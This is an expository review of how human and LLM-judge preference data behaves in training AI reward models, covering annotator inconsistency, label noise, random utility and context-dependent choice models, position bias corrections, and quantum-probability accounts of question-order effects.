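The position of a response seems to have little effect on human annotators. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they favoured the second response by a margin of 5.1 percent, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which could explain the margin. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI judgments in several languages, tested the effect more directly by repeating a random 10 percent of comparisons with the options flipped. The human verdicts matched more than 90 percent of the time on average, and the mismatches include ordinary inconsistency as well as any effect of position.

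Language-model judges can be more sensitive to response order than people are. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), all three models tested favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time. People chose it almost exactly half the time, but the split would also be about even, whatever their position bias, if the researchers had shuffled the pairs after people judged them. Shuffling the pairs before annotation is an easy way to stop a position bias from consistently helping one system's responses.

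The effect of sequence is much less clear. An annotator who has just read five poor answers may be generous to a mediocre sixth, but no published work seems to measure the size of this effect in preference data. Lambert says the influence of small changes to the annotation interface is also poorly studied.

Some evidence suggests that people may score the same request differently when it is worded differently. In the *PluriHarms* (2026) dataset, annotators in the United States rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of cases, an annotator's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

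The averages suggest that the score differences had more than one cause. Two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65, so one wording consistently seemed worse. Two requests for advice on finding security flaws in an app averaged 48 and 49, even though 22 percent of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. These differences largely cancelled out, as random errors would. Without repeated scores for identical wording, we can't tell how much of the individual variation was noise. The comparison also depends on one researcher's judgment that the requests were equivalent, and people scored prompts rather than AI responses.

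### Which answers count as preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers sort annotations by what lies behind them before deciding how to combine them.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, but the task demands an answer | Scores swing widely where there is little to prefer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
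| Constructed preference | A judgment built on the spot from whatever stands out | The answer changes with wording or emphasis | Improve the question and interpret with care |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a flaw in how it measures judgment | Scores make no sense, such as praise for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | The answer holds across time and wording | Train on it, and preserve real disagreement |

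They suggest that developers test annotators' consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, or asking about different items that involve the same value. They calculate that repeating 5 percent of the items, the simplest test, would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They recommend at least 20 other items before each repeat so that annotators don't just remember their first answer.

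Consistency tests cannot show whether annotators interpret a question the same way. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all four tests, as will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". If the two disagree, a developer may conclude that they have different values when they are answering different questions. Interviews or statistical comparisons between groups can reveal the different interpretations.

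When Ghafouri and colleagues applied their scheme to the 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk. This is unsurprising, because the researchers identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. PRISM's responses also come from longer conversations, so a reply to "thank you" may have seemed better or worse because of what came before it.

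The tests do not correspond exactly to the categories either. One person scored an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The framework links changes over time to non-attitudes, but the researchers called this a constructed preference because the AI's answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical data. For now, a developer can use the tests to find unstable judgments, but needs other evidence to explain them.

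### Bad labels and inconsistent annotators

Wu trained reward models of two sizes on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after randomly reversing between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 percent of labels were reversed for the smaller model, and about 33 percent for the larger. Accuracy was much less sensitive. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. This is mathematically expected, because random errors shrink score gaps long before they change the order of the responses.

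Unevenly distributed errors can do more damage than random ones. Wu found that reversing the 30 percent of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If annotators' real mistakes are concentrated in close comparisons, an experiment that reverses labels at random will underestimate the harm.

Wu then tested the effect on best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. Reward models trained on corrupted labels picked from up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored their picks. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were corrupted, and disappeared when half were wrong. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as N increased, so a developer who checked only those scores would think the responses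 were improving.

Some of these results were bound to happen, because reversing half the labels at random removes all the information in them, and the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of four even if the scores are meaningless. Wu's human experiment also doesn't measure how corrupted real data is, because unnoticed swaps on an explanation page are not wrong labels. The training results show what would follow from a given error rate, but the rate in real data remains unknown.

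One possible remedy is to remove inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in PluriHarms by dividing annotators at the median level of inconsistency and simulating panels of five. They report that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering would make the ratings stricter as well as less noisy.

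The study measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's scores, rather than across repeated ratings of the same prompt. By this measure, someone who gives every self-harm prompt 100 would look more consistent than someone who gives a request for safety advice 20 and a request for dangerous instructions 95, even though the second person may be the more careful judge. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

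The number of changed verdicts is also hard to interpret. An appendix reports 17 changes when only the more consistent half of the annotators judged the prompts and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't give the total behind the 18.6 percent. Small panels sometimes change their verdict by chance, so it would help to know how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed.

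In the same data, inconsistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, and age, education and politics predicted almost none of it. Removing annotators therefore addresses the smaller source of variation. Developers may gain more by finding the questions that produce unstable answers, then rewriting those questions or putting them to more people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

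## How much context dependence can random utility models absorb?

Bradley–Terry is the simplest of many random utility models. Random utility models that drop its assumption of independent draws can explain much apparent context dependence without assuming that anyone's preferences change.

### Correlated draws and mixed populations

In the pet example from Xu and colleagues, adding "feline" cuts the share of "dog" from one half to one third under Bradley–Terry's many-option form, because "cat" and "feline" get independent utility draws and so have two chances to beat "dog". If their draws are always equal, "dog" stays at one half and the cat words get a quarter each.

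Most pairs of AI responses are neither exact duplicates nor wholly unrelated. The nested logit model handles such cases by grouping similar options, with a number λ between 0 and 1 for how independently their utilities vary. In the pet example, it gives

P(dog) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

When λ is 1, the draws are independent and "dog" wins one third of the time. When λ is 0.5, it wins 41 percent of the time, and as λ approaches 0, its share approaches one half.

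Mixed logit gets a similar result by dividing the population into types, each with its own scores. If type k makes up a share π_k of the population and gives option x the score s_k(x), then

P(x from menu C) = Σ_k π_k × e^(s_k(x)) / Σ_(y in C) e^(s_k(y))

Suppose half the population scores "dog" at 5 and both "cat" and "feline" at 0, and the other half does the reverse. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" lowers the share of "dog" only from 50 to 49.5 percent. The group violates IIA even though every member satisfies it, as Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) point out in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*.

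### Two limits on every random utility model

However the draws are correlated, regularity still holds, because an option that beats every rival on a longer menu also beats those on a shorter one:

P(a from {a, b, c}) ≤ P(a from {a, b})

A random utility model that mixes types of people still can't produce the attraction effect, because the inequality holds for each type and therefore for their average.

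Preference cycles have a limit too. Three equally common rankings can produce a majority cycle in which each option wins two thirds of the time, as in the earlier example of A, B and C. But no single ranking can agree with all three preferences in the cycle, because A would then rank above itself. Averaging over any population gives

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

A ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so under any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. A cycle in which each option wins 90 percent of the time would add up to 2.7, so no mixture can produce it. Regenwetter and colleagues tested individuals against this limit, writing P(C over A) as 1 − P(A over C). The limit is looser for longer cycles. A ranking of ten options can agree with nine of the ten preferences in a cycle, so a population of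 perfectly consistent people could prefer each of ten responses to the next, and the last to the first, 90 percent of the time.

Whatever scores A, B and C receive, at least one majority preference in each of these cycles will contradict them. If each pair appears equally often in the data, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A developer could mistake the even split for indifference, though every person has a strict ranking. Given such a cycle, Nash learning instead mixes the three responses.

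### How duplicates can reward the wrong response

Xu and colleagues show that assuming IIA can lead training to favour responses that most people like less. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 percent prefer another. If a menu contains two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority splits its votes, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. A reward model that matches these shares gives the minority's answer the highest score, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the same people compared one answer of each kind, the majority's answer would score higher by 0.41.

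In their simplified setting, a kind of answer gets the higher score if its share of people's choices from mixed menus exceeds its share of the answers in those menus. In a mixed pair, each kind makes up half the menu, so the majority's kind wins. But in their simulation, the starting language model produced the majority's kind 80 percent of the time, so that kind made up about 66 percent of the answers in mixed menus of four. Only 60 percent of people chose it, which was less than its share, so training favoured the other kind.

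They also tested the problem with a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Each menu contained answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which gave more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time. When the menus contained one answer from each system, the trained reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test pairs. When they contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50 percent. Each GPT-4 answer was then chosen only about 23 percent of the time, less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer, which was chosen 30 percent of the time. The experiment used one question and simulated annotators, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it matters.

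The argument from Sun and colleagues that only the order of the scores matters doesn't help here, because the order itself is wrong.

The risk depends on the training method as well as the size of the menu.

| Training method | Pairs | Three or more responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model followed by tuning | Favours the majority's kind | Can favour the minority's kind |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Favours the majority's kind | Can favour the minority's kind |
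| Inclusive learning | Can favour the minority's kind | Can favour the minority's kind |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | Can favour the minority's kind | Not analysed |

DPO uses the same formula as standard reward learning but adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Inclusive learning aims for output that reflects the population's range of tastes, so if people split 60–40 between two kinds of answer, 60 percent of the output should be the kind the majority prefers. The method treats the probability of generating a response as that response's strength in comparisons. To match people's choices, each majority answer should therefore be 1.5 times as likely as each minority answer. But if there are 10 possible majority answers and 100 possible minority answers, the total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, and only 13 percent of the output is the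 kind most people prefer. SLiC, which tries to make each chosen response more likely than the rejected one by a set margin, has a similar flaw. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, since a long answer usually has more possible wordings.

Standard pairwise training avoids vote splitting because each response is compared with only one other at a time. Breaking longer menus into pairs may help for the same reason, though Xu and colleagues warn that this could have other flaws. Some newer methods still use longer menus and assume IIA. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), for instance, describes a reward model that lets annotators reject every response. The paper treats IIA as a tolerable approximation in that setting but recommends a richer model for correlated responses.

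Duplicates can also distort pairwise training when annotators disagree. Suppose 70 percent of people rank three responses B, A, C and 30 percent rank them A, C, B. B beats each rival 70 percent of the time. A beats B 30 percent of the time and always beats C, for an average of 65 percent. If we add a near-copy of C and compare every pair again, B's average stays at 70 percent, but A's rises to 77 percent because A always beats the copy too. When every pair appears equally often, standard reward fitting ranks responses by their average win rate, so it now ranks A above B, even though the same 70 percent of people still prefer B to A.

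In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard fitting is vulnerable to such near-copies. They propose weighting each response by how distinctive it is, so that C and its copy roughly share the weight C had alone. They prove that adding a close enough copy then barely changes any score. In a case study, they trained reward models on descriptions of Paris, with a language model simulating three kinds of annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard model's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores stayed about the same. They designed the case study to expose the problem and say it does not show how common such copies are in practice.

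### Letting utility depend on the menu

To explain violations of regularity, a model must let utilities change with the menu. The most general version, the universal logit model, gives every option a separate utility in every possible menu. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a more manageable version, the context-dependent random utility model (CDM). In the CDM, each option on the menu raises or lowers the utility of every other option by a fixed amount. If u_xz is the effect of option z on option x, then

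P(x from menu C) = exp(Σ_(z in C, z ≠ x) u_xz) / Σ_(y in C) exp(Σ_(z in C, z ≠ y) u_yz)

In the headphones example of the attraction effect, A and B split buyers evenly until a decoy changes the shares to 55 percent for A, 43 percent for B and 2 percent for the decoy. The CDM fits these shares if the decoy adds 0.25 to A's utility and nothing to B's, and the effects of A and B on the decoy's utility add up to −3.07. Despite its name, the CDM is not a random utility model in the usual sense, because its utilities change with the menu. It can therefore violate regularity by a wide margin. In one example from Seshadri and colleagues, an option is chosen 11 percent of the time against either of two rivals alone, but 80 percent of the time when both are present.

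The CDM has far fewer free parameters than the universal logit model once there are more than a few options.

| Number of options | Logit | CDM | Universal logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 29 | 129 |
| 20 | 19 | 379 | 9,437,185 |

Seshadri and colleagues reduce the number further with a low-rank version. It gives each option x a short list of numbers t_x for how it responds to other options, and another list c_x for how it affects them. The effect of z on x is then

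u_xz = c_z · t_x

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For 120 options, the full CDM has 14,279 free parameters, but lists of length two need only 480 numbers.

They tested the CDM on surveys of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled to work (5,029 choices) and to shops (3,157 choices). The CDM predicted held-out choices better than logit and mixed logit, and a statistical test strongly rejected IIA (p = 10^−7). In another data set, people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A beach stands out beside two mountains but not beside another beach, so no fixed score for each photograph could explain the choices. The low-rank CDM again did best and clearly beat the full version, which had more parameters than there were choices.

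*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of the size of the gain. The paper compares its own neural network, which can include the joint effects of several options, with logit and with a model equivalent to the full CDM. The table converts the results into the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model gave to travellers' actual choices in held-out data.

| Model | Trips to work | Trips to shops |
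|---|---|---|
| Logit | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Pairwise context effects | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| DeepHalo | 44.6% | 21.7% |

Most of the improvement came from pairwise effects. A version of DeepHalo limited to the effects of one or two other options at a time fitted the shopping data almost as well as the unrestricted version.

Applying the CDM to human feedback on AI is harder because most of that feedback comes in pairs. When people compare only A and B, their choices depend on u_AB − u_BA. Adding 1 to both terms leaves every prediction about that pair unchanged but can alter predictions for larger menus. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size cannot determine the model's parameters. A developer therefore cannot infer from ordinary pairwise data how annotators would react to a third response. The CDM can still fit any pattern of pairwise choices, including the 90 percent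 cycle that no random utility model can produce.

A language model also rarely gives the same response twice, so learning a separate effect for each pair of responses is impractical. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) uses features of the options instead. In its restaurant example, people care more about speed when the restaurants on offer are cheap and more about wine when they are expensive. The model learns how the average features of the available options change the weight people give to each feature. In the same way, annotators might care more about brevity when all the responses they are comparing are long, and such a model could apply this effect to new responses.

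### Adding a term for position

Position effects need a much smaller change. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add one number, k, for each language model that judges pairs of responses. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

s_A − s_B + k if A comes first, and s_A − s_B − k if A comes second

where s_A and s_B are the scores. If A scores one point more than B and k is 0.5, the judge picks A 82 percent of the time when it comes first and 62 percent when it comes second. With no position effect, the figure would be 73 percent.

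A common alternative is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes both methods and calls the position term "home advantage". Averaging keeps responses in the right order but distorts the gaps between them. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, and the judge has a strong position bias (k = 2). After averaging, A beats B 61 percent of the time, B beats C 61 percent, and A beats C 74 percent. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply 71 percent for the third, so no set of scores fits all three exactly.

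If one system's responses always come first, no amount of data can separate its quality from the effect of position. Showing some pairs in both orders solves this. Cai and colleagues prove that a loop of comparisons can also work, even if no pair appears twice. For example, a developer could show A before B, B before C, and C before A. When we add the three log-odds, the score gaps cancel, leaving 3k, or three times the position effect. However, a real preference cycle would also make this sum nonzero, so showing pairs in both orders is safer.

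Length is harder to correct for than position because a developer can change a response's position without changing the response itself, but can't change its length without producing a different response. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a developer therefore can't tell from comparisons alone whether a judge overvalues long responses or those responses are better.

### Can a model with enough context terms fit anything?

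The universal logit model can absorb any context dependence. A modeller can set each option's utility on each menu to the logarithm of its share there and match any set of choices perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. The same is true of the CDM when there are only three options, because it has five free parameters to match five free probabilities. It can reproduce the results of any attraction experiment with two products and a decoy, as could any other model with that much freedom.

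With more options, the CDM rules out many patterns. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether it would detect context effects that weren't there by simulating choices that satisfied IIA among six options. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a test based on the CDM wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5 percent of the time. A test based on the universal logit model wrongly rejected it far more often unless there was a lot of data.

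Unnecessary terms can also make predictions worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports a simulation in which the judge had no bias. Ordinary Bradley–Terry found 86 percent of the best items, while a model that also estimated bias found 79 percent.

Good predictions on new data still do not prove that the menu affected anyone's choice. In an example from Tomlinson and colleagues, a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25 percent of the time, and the rest are dog people, who do so 75 percent of the time. Adding a fish to the menu changes nobody's chance of choosing a dog, but three quarters of dog people and only a quarter of cat people see a menu with a fish. In the pooled data, people choose a dog 50 percent of the time without a fish on the menu and 70 percent of the time with one, which looks like a violation of regularity. The CDM would predict new choices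 well as long as each group kept seeing the same mix of menus, but its predictions would be wrong if everyone saw the same menu.

Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the San Francisco surveys, where each person's menu contained the transport options available to them. People who like driving, for instance, may be more likely to own a car. The CDM fitted significantly better than logit, but once both models included information about the travellers, its advantage was no longer significant in either survey. But in hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, context effects remained significant after similar adjustments.

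Developers can avoid this problem in annotation projects by randomly choosing which responses each annotator sees. Feedback from everyday use is riskier because, if a chatbot tailors its suggestions to each user, people with different tastes will see different menus. Differences in their choices can then look like context effects even if the menus don't influence anyone.

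## How does quantum probability model a judgment?

Adding a position term to a random utility model corrects for order effects but does not explain them. Quantum models offer the explanation that answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person answers the next. Most of the mathematics is geometry, and the simplest version can be drawn in two dimensions.

### Beliefs as arrows

*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) builds its model from four rules. An arrow of length 1 represents what a person believes. Each possible answer is a direction, and "yes" and "no" to the same question lie at right angles. To find the probability of an answer, we drop a perpendicular from the arrow's tip to the line for that answer, which marks off a shorter arrow called the projection, and square the projection's length. After the person answers,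 the belief arrow turns to point along the answer they gave, and its length is 1 again.

If the angle between the arrow and an answer is θ, the projection has length cos θ, so

P(answer) = cos²θ

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared projections onto "yes" and "no" add up to 1, as probabilities must.

Wang and Busemeyer illustrate this with two survey questions, one about whether Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy and one about whether Al Gore is. If "yes to Clinton" is at 0 degrees, "yes to Gore" is at 45 degrees, and everyone starts with an arrow at about 33 degrees, then someone asked about Clinton first says yes with probability cos²33°, or 0.70. Someone asked about Gore first says yes with probability cos²12°, or 0.96.

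After a "yes" to Clinton, the arrow points to 0 degrees, and after a "no" it points to 90. Both directions are 45 degrees from "yes to Gore", so the probability of a "yes" to Gore is 0.50. The probability of a "yes" to Clinton is also 0.50 when his question comes second. Answering another question first therefore removes the 26-point gap between the two politicians.

The arrow at 33 degrees represents people who do not settle whether Clinton is honest until someone asks. Quantum theorists call this unsettled state a superposition, and random utility models have no counterpart to it. The order effect arises because people are in this state before the first question. If 70 percent of them had already decided that Clinton is honest, 70 percent of the arrows would point to 0 degrees and the other 30 percent to 90 degrees. Clinton's rating would still be 0.70, but Gore's would be only 0.50 even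 when his question came first, and asking about Clinton beforehand would not change it.

Gallup put these questions to 1,002 Americans in September 1997, half of them in each order. Clinton's rating rose from 50 percent when he came first to 57 percent when he came second, while Gore's fell from 68 to 60 percent, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3. The toy example reproduces the shrinking gap but not the rise in Clinton's rating, which falls in the example.

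The poll also has a less obvious regularity. Leaving out people who gave no clear answer, the published proportions correspond to these numbers of respondents:

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 (49.0%) | 243 (56.3%) |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 20 (4.5%) | 11 (2.5%) |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 79 (17.7%) | 86 (19.9%) |
| No to both | 129 (28.9%) | 92 (21.3%) |
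| Answers disagree | 99 (22.1%) | 97 (22.5%) |

Changing the order moved about 7 percent of respondents out of "no to both" and a similar share into "yes to both", but the proportion who thought one man honest and the other not hardly changed. In the toy example it doesn't change at all. The probability that the two answers differ is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.50 with Clinton first and 0.96 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.50 with Gore first.

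A model drawn on a flat page cannot fit the real poll. When each answer is a single line, the probability of a "yes" to Gore after a "yes" to Clinton must equal the probability of a "yes" to Clinton after a "yes" to Gore, because both depend on the same angle. In the poll, these rates were 92 percent and 74 percent, respectively. Wang and Busemeyer therefore allow more dimensions, so that an answer can be a plane or a larger subspace. The rules stay the same. If "yes" is the floor of a room, its probability is the squared length of the shadow the arrow casts on the floor under a light directly overhead.

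### Why the answers disagree equally often

The QQ ("quantum question") equality is the prediction that two yes-or-no questions get one yes and one no equally often, whichever question is asked first. It holds for every arrow and every pair of subspaces, in any number of dimensions.

To see why, let S be the arrow, and let P_A and P_B be the operations that project an arrow onto "yes to A" and "yes to B". If I is the operation that leaves an arrow alone, then I − P_A projects onto "no to A". Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so P_A² = P_A. Someone who answers "yes" to A and then "no" to B applies P_A and then I − P_B. The probability of that sequence is the squared length of the result:

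P(A yes, then B no) = S · (P_A − P_A P_B P_A) S

The other way to disagree is to answer "no" to A and then "yes" to B:

P(A no, then B yes) = S · (P_B − P_A P_B − P_B P_A + P_A P_B P_A) S

When we add the two, the triple products cancel:

P(answers disagree) = S · (P_A + P_B − P_A P_B − P_B P_A) S = S · (P_A − P_B)² S

Asking B first swaps A and B, which turns P_A − P_B into P_B − P_A. Both have the same square, so the probability is the same in either order.

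Geometrically, the last expression is the squared distance between the tips of the two projections, one onto "yes to A" and the other onto "yes to B". This distance is calculated from the person's state before any question is asked, so it cannot depend on which question comes first.

The people in a survey don't need to share a state. If the equality holds for each person, it holds for the average, provided that the two groups differ only in the order of the questions. Some sources state the equality differently. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026), for example, uses the equivalent condition that the two answers agree equally often in both orders.

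The equality leaves the individual ratings free to move in either direction. In Wang and Busemeyer's model, the change in A's rating when A comes second is

2 P(B yes, then A yes) − 2h √(P(A) P(B))

where P(A) and P(B) are the ratings in first position and h, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how similar the two "yes" answers are. A high h pushes ratings down and a low one pushes them up. The Clinton–Gore poll gives two estimates of h, one from each politician's change in rating, and they come out at 0.840 and 0.842. The QQ equality is equivalent to these two estimates being the same.

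This flexibility lets the model fit polls in which being asked second brings two ratings closer together, pushes them apart, raises both or lowers both. But the fit is weak evidence for the model, because researchers estimate h from the same poll they are explaining. The equality is a harder test because it has no adjustable parameters.

### Seventy surveys and two experiments

Wang and Busemeyer first tested the equality on four Gallup polls and two experiments of their own. In the table, a z value above 1.96 or below -1.96 indicates a statistically significant violation of the equality.

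| Questions | People | Disagree in one order | Disagree in the other | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | 879 | 22.1% | 22.5% | −0.11 |
| Are Gingrich and Dole honest? | 814 | 40.3% | 40.6% | −0.09 |
| Do many white people dislike black people, and the reverse? | 945 | 17.9% | 19.8% | −0.74 |
| Should Rose and Jackson be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 968 | 34.2% | 19.0% | 5.30 |
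| Racial hostility, in the laboratory | 224 | 35.3% | 27.8% | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women, in the laboratory | 224 | 20.3% | 16.0% | 0.83 |

The first three polls are close to the prediction, even though question order shifted some ratings by as much as 12 points. The laboratory results are weaker support. The hostility experiment had just over a hundred people per order, so it would have passed the test even if its result had differed from the prediction by up to about 12 points.

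The baseball poll fails the test badly, and Wang and Busemeyer argue that it should. Their proof assumes that only answering the first question changes the person's state before the second. But Gallup's interviewers told respondents about the gambling charges against Pete Rose just before asking about him, and about the bribery charges against "Shoeless" Joe Jackson before asking about Jackson, so respondents heard new information between the two answers. This is a fair reading of the assumption, but the poll's results had already been public for a decade, so explaining the failure hardly counts as a successful prediction.

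Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) reported a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each and two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science, 66 of the surveys were conducted by the Pew Research Center from 2001 to 2011, and the other four were Gallup polls. The researchers concluded that the data strongly supported the equality.

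Busemeyer and Wang (2015) plot the survey results as 70 points. One axis is the change in how often people answer "yes" to A and "no" to B when the question order changes, and the other is the same change for "no" to A and "yes" to B. If the combined frequency of these two answer pairs stays constant, a rise in one must come with an equal fall in the other, so the points should lie on a line through zero with a slope of −1. The correlation was −0.82. Sampling error alone would produce a much weaker negative correlation, roughly −0.2 if each answer pair had a probability of 0.15.

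A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, which may not be the predicted one, but Busemeyer and Wang report that the points do lie close to the predicted line. Surveys in which order has no effect satisfy the equality automatically, so the informative surveys are those in which order changed the answers. Even in those surveys, satisfying the equality does not prove that people follow quantum rules. For example, Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that respondents who sometimes just repeat their first answer can also satisfy it.

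All these surveys and experiments concern attitudes to people and policies, and none asked anyone to compare AI responses. A developer could run the same test by asking annotators whether an answer is accurate and whether it is polite, with half of them getting the questions in reverse order. Ordinary preference data cannot be used for this test, because an annotator who picks one of two responses answers only one question. Swapping the left and right responses does not help, because it changes the display and not the order of judgments.

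Kang tried the test on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, using the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". For 17 of 18 pairs of questions asked directly, the model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer for each question. The probabilities therefore varied too little to reveal much about how the model arrives at a judgment.

### Linda the bank teller

The same geometry can produce non-additive judgments. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who was active in the anti-nuclear movement. They typically judge that she is more likely to be both a feminist and a bank teller than to be a bank teller, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

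Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, propose that people judge "feminist and bank teller" in two steps, as if they were answering one question and then the other. Suppose that Linda's story leaves a reader's arrow at 0 degrees, with "feminist" at 40 degrees and "bank teller" at 80. The direct judgment is

P(bank teller) = cos²80° = 0.03

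The route through "feminist" has two turns of 40 degrees:

P(feminist, then bank teller) = cos²40° × cos²40° = 0.59 × 0.59 = 0.34

The story makes it hard to imagine Linda as a bank teller. But once the reader has accepted that she is a feminist, some of the story's details no longer affect the judgment, and a feminist might well work in a bank. These angles make the effect very large. Busemeyer and Wang draw an example with a smaller effect, in which the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.09.

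The order of the steps matters. A reader who considered "bank teller" first would get 0.03 × 0.59, or about 0.02, and avoid the fallacy. The explanation therefore requires people to consider "feminist" first, which is at least plausible because the story brings feminism to mind.

These angles can also reproduce a related error, the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge "feminist" more likely than "feminist or bank teller". Suppose a reader works out the chance that Linda is neither, starting with "not a bank teller". That chance is cos²10° × cos²40°, or 0.57, which leaves 0.43 for "feminist or bank teller", compared with 0.59 for "feminist" alone.

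In the Gallup poll, the squared length of a projection is the share of people who say "yes", while in the Linda problem it is how likely a single reader judges the statement to be. Using the same formula for both is an extra assumption that the survey results do not test.

The shared formula makes the account easier to check, because it implies that questions which produce the conjunction fallacy should also produce order effects. In their review *Quantum Cognition* (2022), Pothos and Busemeyer report that a 2018 study by Yearsley and Trueblood confirmed this. Such questions should also satisfy the QQ equality when people answer them one after the other. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) tests this prediction, among others, and concludes that the models don't explain the fallacy.

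### How two lines of thought can interfere

The law of total probability breaks down in the Linda example. A reader who first decides whether Linda is a feminist can reach "bank teller" by two routes, with these probabilities:

| Route to "bank teller" | Length of projection | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Through "feminist" | 0.587 | 0.344 |
| Through "not feminist" | −0.413 | 0.171 |

The minus sign means that the second route ends up pointing the opposite way along the "bank teller" line. If the reader settles the question of feminism, we add the squares and get 0.515. If the reader leaves it open, we add the lengths first and square the result, (0.587 − 0.413)², which is 0.03. The difference between the two totals, −0.485, is the interference term:

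P(B) = P(A yes, then B) + P(A no, then B) + interference

In ordinary probability theory, this term is always zero. Here the two routes partly cancel, like waves that meet out of step, but in other cases they reinforce each other.

Positive interference could explain the disjunction effect, in which people would make the same choice whichever way a fact turned out, but choose differently when they don't know the fact. Shafir and Tversky found it in 1992 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew their opponent had defected, 16 percent when they knew their opponent had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know.

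The opponent must have done one thing or the other, so by the law of total probability the last figure should lie between the other two. The interference term therefore has to be at least 0.21. Pothos and Busemeyer describe a model from 2009 that predicts the sign and size of this term from the game's payoffs and people's tendency to bring their beliefs into line with their actions.

The figures from 1992 are nevertheless too extreme for projection alone. Suppose that learning the opponent's move only projects the player's arrow, and let c be the probability of finding that the opponent cooperated. The two routes to cooperation then have lengths √(0.16c) and √(0.03(1 − c)). Even if they reinforce each other perfectly, the squared length of their sum is at most 0.16 + 0.03 for any c, so interference could raise cooperation to 19 percent at most, not the observed 37. To fit the figures exactly,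 a model would have to let news about the opponent change the player in some further way.

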